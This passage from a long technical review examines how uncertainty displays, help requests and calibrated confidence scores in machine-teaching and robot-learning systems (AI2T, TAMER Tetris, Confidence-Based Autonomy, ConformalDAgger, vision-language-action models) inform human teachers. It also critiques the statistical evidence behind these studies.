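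They present this as an idea for future work, and it would not always work. In the six-example case, the wrongly graded 1/2 × 1/3 shares a leaf with two correctly graded additions, because all three have a second numerator of 1. The isolated positive example is 1/4 + 2/3, which the teacher graded correctly, so a program that flagged isolated examples would send her to that one instead of to her mistake.

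More examples would help, because once the teacher had correctly graded many multiplications, 1/2 × 1/3 would be the only one in which converting was marked correct, and STAND would probably have to give it its own leaf. But a rare, correctly graded case can also get its own leaf, so she would still have to check each flagged example. In a lesson of 15 problems, that might take only a minute or two.

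## Trainers who were shown an agent's uncertainty or its performance

AI2T's studies had no comparison group that taught without the scores, but an older experiment on a similar display had one. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) asked people to train an agent to play Tetris. Some saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, some saw a graph of its past performance, and some saw neither. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) analyzed the same data further in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*.

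The uncertainty graph drew the most feedback from trainers, but their agents had the lowest average score.

### How TAMER learns from approval

The agent learned through TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. The trainer watches the agent play and presses one key to approve of its latest move (+1) or another to disapprove (-1). Repeated presses make the signal stronger. The trainer gives no demonstrations and does not have to rate every move.

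The agent uses these presses to learn a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the approval it will get for taking action a in state s. In Tetris, the state is the stack of pieces on the board, and the action is where to put the next piece. The agent describes each possible placement by how it would change 46 features of the board, such as the column heights and the number of holes. It then chooses the placement with the highest predicted approval.

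If the agent predicts +0.5 for a placement that leaves a hole and the trainer presses "disapprove" twice, the prediction was 2.5 too high. The agent then lowers its prediction for that placement and for others that change the board in similar ways. The agent considers only the trainer's reaction to the next move, on the assumption that a person judging a move has already thought about its consequences.

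### The two displays

Both displays were bar graphs above the board. The performance graph had one bar for each game, showing how many lines the agent had cleared. The uncertainty graph had one bar for each piece, on an axis marked only "high" and "low".

The agent counted as more certain if the trainer had already given feedback on similar boards:

uncertainty = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

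Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current board to the three most similar boards that have received feedback. Each distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two boards' features.

If the three distances are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. Once the trainer gives feedback, the current board becomes its own nearest match, at a distance of 0. The other two distances are then 10 and 20, so the uncertainty drops to 6.

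Approval, disapproval and mistaken presses all lower the bar equally. The formula measures how much of the game the feedback has covered, not whether the agent has learned to play well. Li and colleagues chose it because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible.

The learning algorithm did not use either graph, so apart from chance, the displays could affect the agents only by changing what the trainers did.

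### Who took part

The researchers recruited 70 people aged 19 to 63 from more than ten countries and divided them evenly and at random among the three conditions. Participants trained their agents online, as often as they liked over seven days. The instructions explained the graph to participants who had one, whereas the AI2T researchers left people to notice the scores themselves.

The analysis covers only 51 people: 16 with no graph, 19 with the uncertainty graph and 16 with the performance graph. The researchers excluded the other 19 participants because they either never started training or trained more than one agent by coming back under the wrong ID. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, particularly when some are excluded for coming back to train again.

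### More training and more feedback

The table compares each group's average with that of the trainers who had no graph.

| Compared with no graph | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | +128% | +220% |
| Pieces placed during training | +274% | +565% |
| Key presses | +390% | +165% |

Both graphs kept people training for longer. Trainers with the performance graph mostly watched more games, while those with the uncertainty graph also gave more feedback on each move. Dividing key presses by pieces gives the uncertainty group about 1.3 times as many presses per piece as the group with no graph, and the performance group 0.4 times as many.

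There is fairly good evidence that the uncertainty graph increased feedback (p = 0.016) and weaker evidence that it increased training time (p = 0.05). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them.

A few enthusiastic trainers may also account for much of the increase. The longest training run lasted about 20,000 pieces, whereas every trainer who wasn't shown a graph had stopped by 2,800.

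### Did the agents play better?

After training, the researchers ran each agent for 20 games without further feedback. Agents whose trainers saw no graph cleared an average of 926.5 lines per game. The average was 34% higher (1,241.8) for agents whose trainers saw the performance graph and 30% lower (645.1) for those whose trainers saw the uncertainty graph.

Neither difference from the group with no graph was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). The 95% intervals calculated from those p-values run from roughly 1,100 fewer lines to 500 more for the effect of the uncertainty graph, and from about 700 fewer to 1,300 more for the performance graph. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether either graph made the agents better or worse.

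Li and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are not significant, but they write that the uncertainty graph "worsens the agent's learning", pointing out that the group that saw it did consistently worse throughout training. However, each test used the same agents, so a chance difference between the groups could easily persist from one test to the next.

In this experiment, much more feedback did not clearly improve the agents' performance. The uncertainty group pressed the keys almost five times as often as the group with no graph, but its agents had a lower average score.

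### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the management saying "you get what you measure," meaning that people work to improve whatever number they can see, sometimes at the expense of the real goal. On this account, trainers who saw the number of lines cleared tried to make the agent clear more lines, while trainers who saw the uncertainty bar tried to lower it.

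To test this, the researchers looked at which boards received feedback. They used principal component analysis, which condenses many features into a few summary numbers. The first number mostly reflected the height of the stack and the number of holes. The second reflected the stack's shape, from high in the middle to high at the sides.

After the first 600 pieces, trainers with the performance graph gave feedback mainly on fairly level stacks. Those with the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a much wider range of stacks, including many that were high in the middle. In the uncertainty group, trainers whose feedback was more focused had better agents.

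This fits the explanation, but cause and effect could also be reversed. An agent that plays badly builds uneven stacks, which gives its trainer more of them to comment on. The uncertainty group also gave nearly twice as much feedback as the performance group, which would cover a wider range of boards even if both groups chose what to comment on in the same way. The 2013 paper also describes feedback from the group with no graph as unselective, yet that group's agents had a higher average score than the uncertainty group's.

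For a simulation in the 2015 paper, Li and colleagues assumed that a distracted trainer still judges clearly good and bad moves honestly but sometimes presses a key at random after a move she has no opinion about, to lower the bar on the graph. They took the training records from the group with no graph, added random approval or disapproval to some moves that had received no feedback, and trained new agents on the altered records.

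Adding random feedback to 25% of those moves produced agents with about the same average uncertainty and final score as those in the real uncertainty group. The 25% rate fit the uncertainty during the first 400 pieces, but 50% fit better afterward, once the agents had mostly stopped improving. The researchers suggest that trainers became more distracted at that point.

The simulation shows that random key presses could produce the observed averages, but not that trainers actually pressed keys at random. The researchers picked the rate that matched the results, and nobody asked trainers why they pressed a key. The lower score that the simulation reproduces may also be due to chance.

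### Can a teacher raise the score without improving the agent?

If a display changes how people teach, AI2T's certainty scores may affect the lessons as well as show their progress. That would be useful if a low score led the teacher to a real gap in what the agent had learned, but harmful if she started teaching just to raise the scores.

A teacher can get high certainty scores by repeating familiar problems. Once an agent has learned to convert fractions using several addition problems with different denominators, it will probably score 100% on the next one. A teacher who keeps entering these problems will keep seeing high scores, even though the agent still makes mistakes on multiplication problems.

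The Tetris data do not show people doing this. Trainers with the uncertainty graph spread their feedback over a wider range of boards. They had little to gain from familiar boards, where the graph's bar was already low, and they could not choose the boards, which depended on the agent's moves and the random pieces. A teacher using AI2T chooses every problem herself, so she could do it, but whether teachers would is untested. In AI2T's uncontrolled user studies, the people who used the scores said they looked for low ones.

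Careless grading is closer to what Li and colleagues suspected. A teacher who is unsure about an action scored at 60% might mark it correct just to move on, and even a wrong grade can raise the scores of similar actions. In Tetris, pressing either key lowered the uncertainty bar. In AI2T, marking an action incorrect tends to remove it from the list, so carelessly marking an action either correct or incorrect could make the screen look better.

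The performance graph avoids this problem because a trainer can't raise the number of lines cleared without improving the agent's play. But Tetris counts lines automatically, while a new tutor has no automatic score until someone writes an answer key. The nearest substitute might be the share of the agent's proposals that the teacher marked correct in each problem, though she could raise that share without improving the agent by choosing easy problems.

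Researchers can make the same mistake as teachers if they judge a display by the number it shows. In *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), people guided a robot arm through cleaning tasks while a screen or an inflatable pad conveyed the robot's uncertainty, and success was measured partly by how far that uncertainty fell. Li and colleagues' uncertainty graph would have been a success by that measure.

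### Later experiments with teachers and reviewers

Later studies give some evidence that showing uncertainty can help people find errors. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 120 people corrected the boxes that a program had drawn around objects in images. Those who could see how uncertain the program was about each box's position produced more accurate boxes (one-tailed p = 0.015). This evidence is stronger than the Tetris study's because the experiment had more people and a clear result on quality. But the participants were correcting finished output, which is more like grading a list of proposals than choosing lessons or deciding when to stop teaching.

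A small study of robot teaching also found a benefit. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) had 12 people teach a robot arm to assemble a chair. Each person taught it once with no display, once with a computer screen, and once with an augmented-reality headset and a wristband. Both displays marked the points the robot planned to reach and signaled where it was unsure. The robot measured its uncertainty by how much several separately trained models disagreed.

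In 35% of trials without a display, people misjudged which chair leg the robot was working on and so corrected the wrong part of the task. They made no such mistakes with either display, and the robot's errors after teaching were significantly smaller. But people would have known from the planned points alone which leg the robot was reaching for, so the uncertainty signal may have contributed little.

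The evidence is less encouraging when people use uncertainty to choose what to teach. In *Deep Learning Uncertainty in Machine Teaching*, non-experts trained a program to recognize images of cards. Those who relied on its uncertainty to choose training examples did not significantly improve its training, and they were no better at predicting its answers.

Telling teachers only whether a lesson worked may not help much either. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people in three groups of 50 taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle. Those who got no feedback after each lesson averaged 68% of the maximum score. Those who were told only whether the robot had learned anything averaged 73%, which was not a significant improvement (p = 0.17).

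Everyone had to state what they meant to teach, but only the third group received feedback that reflected whether the robot had learned it. This group reached 81%, significantly more than the group with no feedback (p = 0.003). In the second group, a teacher who meant to teach "large" but accidentally taught "small" would have received positive feedback. A certainty score can likewise be high when an agent has learned something its teacher didn't intend.

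*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) is the study closest to the stopping problem. In it, 30 people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins by color, fill, number or shape. After each card, the agent stated a possible part of the rule, beginning with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". Teachers earned an extra dollar for ending the lesson at the moment the agent had learned the rule, and less the further off they were.

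Each person taught three versions of the agent. One version estimated what the teacher believed it knew. When that belief seemed wrong, the agent named the feature the teacher appeared to be teaching and another that was still possible. For example, if the teacher seemed to think the agent had settled on shape, the agent might say that the rule could still depend on fill. The other two versions gave two ordinary confidence statements instead, one version at the same kind of moment and the other at random.

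After these two-part messages, teachers chose cards that ruled out more of the remaining possibilities than with either other version (p < 0.003 for both). This suggests that AI2T could use similar messages instead of a bare percentage. STAND already keeps several questions that fit the examples equally well, so AI2T could show a teacher that converting might depend on different denominators or on the second numerator being 1. She would then know which kind of problem to enter next.

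The effect on stopping was weaker. Teachers made somewhat fewer premature attempts to end the lesson with the version that named alternatives, but the difference could be due to chance (p < 0.10). The number of unnecessary cards they placed after the agent had learned the rule did not differ significantly. All three versions expressed confidence in words, so the experiment could not test whether seeing an agent's confidence helps teachers stop at a better time.

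## Robots that ask their teacher for help when confidence is low

In the studies covered so far, a person looked at the agent's uncertainty and decided what to do about it. Some robots instead use their own confidence to decide when to ask the teacher for help. They work alone when their confidence is high and stop to request a demonstration when it is low, so the teacher can follow their progress by how often they ask.

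*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) turned asking the teacher for help at low confidence into a general method. Earlier systems also did this, but their designers picked the confidence cutoff by hand. Confidence-Based Autonomy calculates its cutoffs from the demonstrations.

### Two tests before every action

The agent describes each situation with a list of numbers, such as its distances from nearby cars. A classifier trained on the teacher's demonstrations picks one of a few possible actions and gives a confidence score. Before acting, the agent checks that the situation is familiar and that the confidence is high enough. If either test fails, it pauses and asks the teacher for a demonstration, which becomes a new training example.

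For the familiarity test, the agent finds the demonstrated situation most similar to its current one. It asks the teacher for help if the distance between the two is at least three times the average distance between a demonstrated situation and its nearest neighbor. For example, if that average is 2 units, the agent asks for help when the closest demonstrated situation is 6 or more units away.

Confidence alone could miss situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Chernova and Veloso give the example of demonstrations that form a ring around an empty region. Many classifiers would be most confident at the center of the ring, where they have no examples.

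The confidence test is meant to identify situations where the demonstrations conflict, but a single cutoff for every action does this badly. In one of Chernova and Veloso's illustrations, the classifier can separate two actions perfectly, yet the cutoff marks 28% of the examples as uncertain, so the agent would ask for help when it can already choose the right action. In another, the examples of two actions overlap, and the cutoff is too low to flag the overlap. Raising the cutoff would fix the second problem but worsen the first.

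Confidence-Based Autonomy sets a separate cutoff for each of the classifier's decision boundaries. It trains the classifier on some of the demonstrations and tests it on the rest. The cutoff for each boundary is the average confidence of the mistakes made there. Suppose the classifier wrongly chose "move left" three times, with confidences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. The cutoff is then 0.65, so the agent asks for help if the classifier chooses "move left" with a confidence of 0.62, but not with 0.75.

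One of those three mistakes was above the new cutoff, so the agent would not ask for help if it made a similar mistake again. Chernova and Veloso use the average so that a few noisy examples do not make the agent too cautious, and they suggest the maximum for a stricter test. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-back demonstrations, which could easily happen by luck when there are few demonstrations, the cutoff is zero and only the familiarity test can trigger a request.

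The teacher watches the agent and corrects the mistakes it makes confidently. She sees a mistake only after the decision that caused it, so the agent stores the situation in which it chose each action and attaches her correction to that situation. For example, if the agent drives too close to another car, she might indicate that it should have changed lanes earlier.

### Five ways to teach a simulated driver

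Chernova and Veloso tested the method on a simulated highway with three lanes and two shoulders. The agent's car traveled at 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph. It could not brake, so at each step it had to stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. The distance readings contained random noise.

Every agent started with the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of driving. The researchers then compared five ways of choosing more demonstrations. They tested each agent on 1,000 time steps of traffic that it had not trained on and measured its collision rate, the share of steps it spent touching another car. Driving straight down the middle lane would give a collision rate of 30%.

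| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher anticipates what the agent needs | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent asks, one fixed cutoff | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent asks, calculated cutoffs | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Agent asks and teacher corrects | 703 | 0% |

The calculated cutoffs halved the number of demonstrations compared with the fixed cutoff, even though the fixed cutoff was the best of several tried. But only the two methods with corrections eliminated collisions.

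The agent taught only through corrections needed about 150 fewer demonstrations than the agent taught with the full method, which could also ask for help. Chernova and Veloso attribute the difference to requests in situations where the agent would have acted correctly anyway. But the agent that never asked needed the teacher's constant attention, and it had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the agent that asked. For a physical robot, avoiding 90 collisions might be well worth the 150 extra demonstrations.

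The only teacher was one of the two researchers, and the results appear to come from one training run per method. The difference between 1.9% and 2.7% could therefore be chance. The contrast between agents that received corrections and agents that did not is more convincing, because the teacher had no way to point out the uncorrected agents' mistakes.

### When the requests stop

A falling number of requests for help is a natural sign that teaching is nearly done. Chernova's (2009) thesis, *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, describes a typical pattern. The robot asks often at first but soon chooses 80% to 90% of its actions alone. It then improves more slowly until it stops asking.

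In one test, a four-legged robot used an early version of the method, with a fixed cutoff, to learn to walk around a small maze. It needed 53 demonstrations over five laps and then completed ten more laps correctly without asking for help. By the same calculation as for the ten fraction problems, ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per lap. They are also little evidence of how the robot would do in other mazes.

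An agent can stop asking for help before its teaching is finished. In the driving experiment, both agents that relied only on requests stopped asking, yet they still hit other cars in 3.8% and 1.9% of time steps. Most of these collisions happened when the agent changed lanes too close to another car. The agents were confident in those decisions, so they did not ask for help.

In the full method, 83% of all demonstrations came from the agent's requests, but 73% of the last 100 came from the teacher's corrections. By then the agent rarely asked for help, and the remaining errors were ones it could not detect. A teacher who stopped when requests became rare would have left those errors in place. Chernova and Veloso's rule for the full method is to stop only when the agent neither asks for help nor causes collisions.

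An agent may also ask for help less often for reasons unrelated to how well it acts. Each demonstration makes similar situations familiar, even if the teacher demonstrated the wrong action. The uncertainty bar in the Tetris experiment had the same weakness, because any key press lowered it. An agent that practices only in light traffic may stop asking before it has faced a difficult case.

An agent can also keep asking for help after it has nothing left to learn. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, its teacher may sometimes go left and sometimes right. These conflicting examples keep the classifier's confidence low, so the robot keeps asking. Chernova and Veloso addressed this in a later version that explicitly represents the choice between equally good actions.

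How well requests for help work depends on how confidence is measured. In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues compared four measures in 200 simulated mazes. They trained robots by trial and error and stopped early so that about 8% of the learned actions were wrong. With each measure, the robots asked for help in the 15% of states where confidence was lowest.

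The best measure used the stability of the robot's recent estimates of an action's value. It made the robot ask for help with 82.7% of its wrong actions and 9.1% of its right ones. Right actions were much more common, so by these figures about 55% of the requests were still unnecessary. Counting how often the robot had visited a state worked worst overall. The robot had visited states near its starting point most often, whether or not it had learned the right action there.

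Crockett and colleagues also had seven people supervise a robot while they played a memory game. The robot reached an average of 24 targets in two minutes when it asked for help, compared with 19.3 when people decided for themselves when to take over (one-tailed p = 0.009). The study was small, but it suggests that requests for help are useful to a supervisor who can't watch all the time. It did not test whether these requests help a teacher know when to stop teaching.

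### Setting a margin from past errors

A classifier's confidence depends on its training examples, so it can stay high after conditions change. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) instead based a robot's uncertainty on how far its recent predictions had been from its teacher's actions. Their method, ConformalDAgger, uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

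Suppose a robot predicts where its teacher would move the robot's hand next and has recorded 19 past errors. To cover 90% of cases, it takes the 18th smallest error, say 3 cm, as its margin. If the next error arises under the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th smallest when added to the list, and in the first 18 ranks it is no larger than 3 cm. The teacher's choice therefore has at least a 90% chance of being within 3 cm of the prediction.

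This works for any prediction method because an inaccurate one gets a wide interval. But past errors must be representative of the next one, which they are not if the teacher changes how she does the task.

Online conformal prediction drops that requirement by adjusting the margin after each answer from the teacher:

new margin = old margin + step × (miss − target miss rate)

Here "miss" is 1 if the teacher's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside (a hit). With a margin of 3 cm, a step of 1 cm and a target miss rate of 10%, a miss widens the margin to 3.9 cm and a hit narrows it to 2.9 cm. One miss widens the margin as much as nine hits narrow it, so the margin tends to settle where about one action in ten is a miss.

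But the teacher does not comment on every action. Zhao and colleagues' version therefore divides the size of each update by the probability of getting feedback at that moment. If the teacher gives feedback 20% of the time, each update is five times as large. A miss then widens the 3 cm margin to 7.5 cm, a hit narrows it to 2.5 cm, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. On average, the margin moves as much as it would with constant feedback.

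The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. Its requests make feedback more likely, so the calculation has to include them. If the teacher has a 20% chance of stepping in and the robot independently has a 50% chance of asking, the probability of feedback is 20% + 50% − 10% = 60%, where the 10% is the chance that both happen. When the robot is certain to ask, the probability is 100% and the update returns to its ordinary size.

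The rest of the method comes from DAgger, a standard way to train robots from demonstrations. The robot practices the task, collects the teacher's actions in the situations it reaches, and adds them to its training data. ConformalDAgger retrains the robot after each round of practice and then resets the margins.

### How long the long run is

Zhao and colleagues prove that the miss rate approaches its target over time, whatever sequence of situations the robot meets. With a constant step and a constant chance of feedback, their limit on the difference is:

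difference from target ≤ (largest possible error + step ÷ chance of feedback) ÷ (step × number of actions)

If errors can't exceed 10 cm, the step is 1 cm and feedback arrives 20% of the time, the miss rate should differ from its 10% target by at most 15 divided by the number of actions. That limit is 1 percentage point after 1,500 actions, but after 100 actions the miss rate could still be as high as 25%. The limit holds only on average over the random timing of feedback, because the margin would never change in a run that happened to get no feedback.

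In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, each attempt at the task lasted at most 100 actions. They acknowledge that robots usually work over short periods, so the guarantee matters less in practice than whether the margins lead to useful requests.

### When the teacher changes the task

In the simulation, a robot arm learned from ten demonstrations to carry a cup to a goal. It then practiced for 15 rounds with a simulated teacher who stepped in 20% of the time. In some runs, the teacher switched to a different goal in the fifth round.

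The researchers compared ConformalDAgger with three other methods. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies on the same data and asks for help when the policies disagree and a separate program predicts that the robot's action will differ from the teacher's. SafeDAgger uses only the separate program. LazyDAgger uses it too, but once the teacher has taken over, it returns control to the robot only when the robot's predictions closely match the teacher's actions.

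When the goal changed, the share of steps with teacher involvement rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The ensemble's policies had all learned the old goal, so their predictions could match and still be wrong. After the change, almost all of the simulated teacher's actions fell outside the ensemble's interval, compared with 40% for ConformalDAgger. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot also followed the new goal more closely. The robot asked for more help with LazyDAgger than with ConformalDAgger.

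ConformalDAgger's miss rate later settled at about 20%, below EnsembleDAgger's 40% but twice the 10% target used in the robot test.

ConformalDAgger had little or no advantage when the teacher kept the same goal. The robot asked for little help and learned about equally well with all four methods. The results were also similar when the researchers changed the robot's starting position but not the goal.

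In the physical test, a person used a virtual-reality controller to show a robot arm how to wipe a line off a whiteboard. After 50 demonstrations with a straight stroke, the person switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for much more help after the switch, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked for only slightly more. LazyDAgger asked in some attempts but not in others. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot made a more distinct zigzag than the EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger robots, though the researchers judged this by looking at the paths. A robot that asks for more help also gets more training data, so the difference may not be due only to better-placed requests.

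A teacher can therefore learn from a rise in requests that a robot she thought was finished no longer does what she wants. But the number of requests also depends on the limit chosen for the interval's width. An appendix to the study's preprint, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), reports that with a strict limit the robot asked 70% to 80% of the time even before anything had changed. With a very loose limit, it might not ask at all. The researchers chose a limit that produced occasional requests at the start, so the low initial rate is not evidence that the robot was well trained.

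ConformalDAgger's uncertainty also differs from AI2T's scores in that the width of its interval depends on recent errors, not on the action the robot is considering. Two very different actions would get the same width if no feedback arrived in between. This matters for grading because the width can show that the robot has recently been making mistakes, but not that its next action is riskier than the last.

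### Calibrating neural robot policies

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn from large collections of demonstrations, not from one teacher. But anyone relying on such a robot still needs to know how likely it is to succeed.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether these models already contain a usable estimate of their chance of success. Some of the models output each movement as a series of discrete choices, such as how far to move the hand in one direction, and assign a probability to every option. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen options and treated the result as the chance that the robot would complete the whole task. They usually calculated this average before the robot's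 first movement.

The experiments tested four models on sets of simulated household tasks, with 500 attempts for each combination of model and task set. There were 22 combinations, including compressed versions of one model. The analysis sorted the attempts by confidence into 12 equal groups and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its success rate.

The gap ranged from 4.6 to 38.1 percentage points. The largest gap came from a model called OpenVLA, on a set of tasks where it succeeded 53% of the time. A high success rate did not guarantee good calibration. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of attempts on one set of tasks but still had a gap of 16.2 points. Since only 2.8% of attempts failed, overconfidence could explain at most 2.8 points of that gap. The rest came from underconfidence, which could lead someone to keep training a robot that was already reliable.

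Zollo and Zemel also tested how much the differences in confidence between attempts mattered by replacing each attempt's confidence with the average for that model and task set. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, generally changed little. The individual confidence scores therefore seem to have added little information about which attempts would fail.

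OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt, then leveled off or became worse. Confidence in an action and the chance of completing the task differ most clearly after an irreversible mistake. For example, a robot that has knocked over a bottle may assign high confidence to its next movement although it can no longer finish the task.

The method of combining the probabilities also affected the gap. AI2T scores a whole problem by its least certain action. For these robots, the mean across a movement did better on average, with a gap of 13.7 points, compared with 27.0 when the movement was scored by its least certain part. One of the four models, MolmoAct, did better with the minimum, so neither rule is best for every system.

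### Recalibrating each part of a movement

Zollo and Zemel tried two ways to improve the scores without changing what the robot does. The first was to reword the instruction in 20 ways and average the robot's confidence across the versions. On one set of tasks, this reduced OpenVLA's gap from 8.8 to 5.3 points. The other three models improved much less, and MolmoAct's gap did not shrink on this measure.

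The second method builds on Platt scaling, the S-shaped rescaling of scores described earlier. The usual version fits one curve to the overall score. But each movement in OpenVLA and MolmoAct has seven parts, including the hand's position and whether the gripper is open, and the calibration gap was up to twice as large for some parts as for others.

A single curve can't correct for this. Suppose one movement has a confidence of 100% for the gripper and 60% for the wrist, while another has 80% for both. Each averages 80%, so one curve must give them the same result. If high confidence in the gripper means little because it is almost always high, the first movement deserves a lower score. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate curve for each part and then averaged the corrected values:

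corrected confidence for a part = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a × original confidence + b)))

The numbers a and b differ for each part. The researchers fitted them to a random 20% of the attempts, tested them on the other 80%, and repeated this 1,000 times. The separate curves consistently gave a smaller gap than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases.

Twenty percent of 500 attempts is 100, and someone has to record whether each one succeeded, which is feasible in a simulator but not in a short lesson. Zollo and Zemel also caution that their results come only from simulation, mostly on tasks similar to the training data. A curve fitted under those conditions might not be accurate in a real kitchen.

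### What each number promises

A figure of 90% has a different meaning in each of these systems.

| Number | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Classifier confidence of 90% | Nothing about how often the action is right, unless someone has checked |
| Conformal coverage of 90% | Over many actions, about 90% of the teacher's choices fall inside the interval |
| Calibrated success chance of 90% | Among many attempts with this score, about 90% succeed |

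The classifier's confidence score does not have to be a percentage. In one of Chernova and Veloso's examples, the calculated cutoffs for the same classifier were about 335 and -69. The agent only has to compare its confidence with the cutoff, so the units do not matter. A teacher would need some explanation to interpret such a number on a screen.

A coverage guarantee applies to the interval and doesn't ensure that the robot's action is accurate. If the margin is 25 cm, a robot's hand could be 20 cm from where the teacher wants it and still count as covered. In the preprint's tests on Amazon stock prices, where the method received the true price only 10% of the time, a larger step raised coverage from 90.3% to 93.7% but made the average interval nine times as wide.

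The calibrated chance is closest to what a teacher wants to know, because it is about success and can differ between attempts. But it is also an average over all attempts with the same score.

### Why 90% coverage does not certify an action

A robot's intervals can have exactly 90% coverage overall and still miss the teacher's action in every hard situation. This happens if, for example, the robot faces 900 easy situations and 100 hard ones, and its intervals contain the teacher's action in all of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this problem, in which one group gets too little coverage and another gets too much. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) likewise points out that a robot whose predictions are wrong is not helped by another robot's precise ones.

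Misses can also cluster in time. On the stock prices, for the version with 90.3% coverage, the longest run of misses averaged about 21 over five trials. If misses were independent, a run that long would almost never happen. For a robot, 21 consecutive misses could ruin an attempt while barely affecting the long-run average.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee of 90% coverage in every individual situation is impossible without assumptions about the data. A robot in a new situation has no past errors from that situation. Unless we assume that similar situations call for similar actions, the teacher might want any action there, and only an interval that includes every possible action would be safe.

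Guarantees for large groups of situations are possible. For example, a teacher could keep separate error records for easy and hard situations and calculate a margin for each. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers ways to measure how much a method's coverage varies between situations, which the overall average doesn't show.

However, each group needs its own data. With the sorting method described earlier, a finite margin requires at least nine past errors from the group for 90% coverage, and at least 99 for 99% coverage. A teacher giving a short lesson might collect that many for the most common steps, but probably not for the rare cases where she most needs to know whether the agent is right.

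## Learners with a proven limit on error

A conformal interval's 90% coverage is an average, so the interval can miss on any particular action. Some learners have a stronger guarantee that, under specific assumptions, they are never wrong when they are certain. A score of 100% in AI2T carries this kind of guarantee only for some preconditions.

### When every remaining rule agrees

The guarantee comes from the version space, the set of all rules the learner considers that agree with every example so far. If the true rule is among those the learner considers and every label is right, the true rule always stays in the version space. So if all the rules in the version space give the same answer about a new action, that answer is correct.

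The learner doesn't need to identify the true rule. In the earlier fraction example, the agent described the conversion step with six yes-or-no features. If the step's preconditions can only be conditions joined by "and", each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, which allows 3^6 = 729 rules. The five examples from that lesson rule out all but one.

| Example | Is converting correct? | Rules left |
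|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + 1/3 | Yes | 64 |
| 2/5 + 1/4 | Yes | 16 |
| 1/4 + 2/4 | No | 14 |
| 1/4 + 2/3 | Yes | 2 |
| 1/2 × 1/3 | No | 1 |

After three examples, all 14 remaining rules accept converting in 3/5 + 1/7 and reject it in 1/4 + 3/4, so the agent could already be certain about both. Converting is also correct for 1/4 + 2/3, but 12 of the 14 rules reject it, which shows that a large majority of the remaining rules can be wrong.

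Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, keep only the strictest and loosest rules in the version space, so the agent does not have to check the rules one by one. After three examples, the strictest rule requires a plus sign, different denominators, a second numerator of 1 and a first denominator other than 4. An action that meets all four conditions satisfies every remaining rule. The three loosest rules each require just one of the last three conditions, so an action that meets none of those three fails every remaining rule.

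Correct examples remove conditions from the strictest rule, and incorrect examples add conditions to the loosest ones. In this lesson, the fourth example reduces the strictest rule to two conditions, a plus sign and different denominators. It also eliminates two of the loosest rules, leaving only "the denominators differ". The fifth example adds the plus sign to that rule, which makes it identical to the strictest rule.

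### How unanimous rules can all be wrong

The argument fails if the agent cannot express the true rule. In the earlier example of multiplying two denominators, the true precondition contained an "or". If the agent can only join conditions with "and", eight possible rules fit the two correct examples, and all of them wrongly accept multiplying the denominators in 3/7 + 1/7.

If the teacher marks that action incorrect, no rule is left, and the agent can at least report that something is wrong with its assumptions. Until then, it has no sign that anything is wrong. The same thing can happen when a precondition depends on something the agent can't detect.

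Allowing "or" in preconditions lets the agent express more rules, but the rules that fit what it has seen then agree less often. If a precondition can join any number of alternatives, one consistent rule accepts each unseen combination of features and another rejects it. The agent could then be certain only about combinations it had already seen.

A wrong label can also remove the true rule. In the earlier case, where the teacher accidentally marks the fifth example in the conversion lesson as correct, the only rule left is "the denominators differ".

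The third danger, and the one that matters most for STAND, is that the search never finds the true rule. STAND's greedy search, as described earlier, can miss a rule that fits every example, although Weitekamp and colleagues write in the AI2T paper that STAND learns essentially every good decision tree that fits the data.

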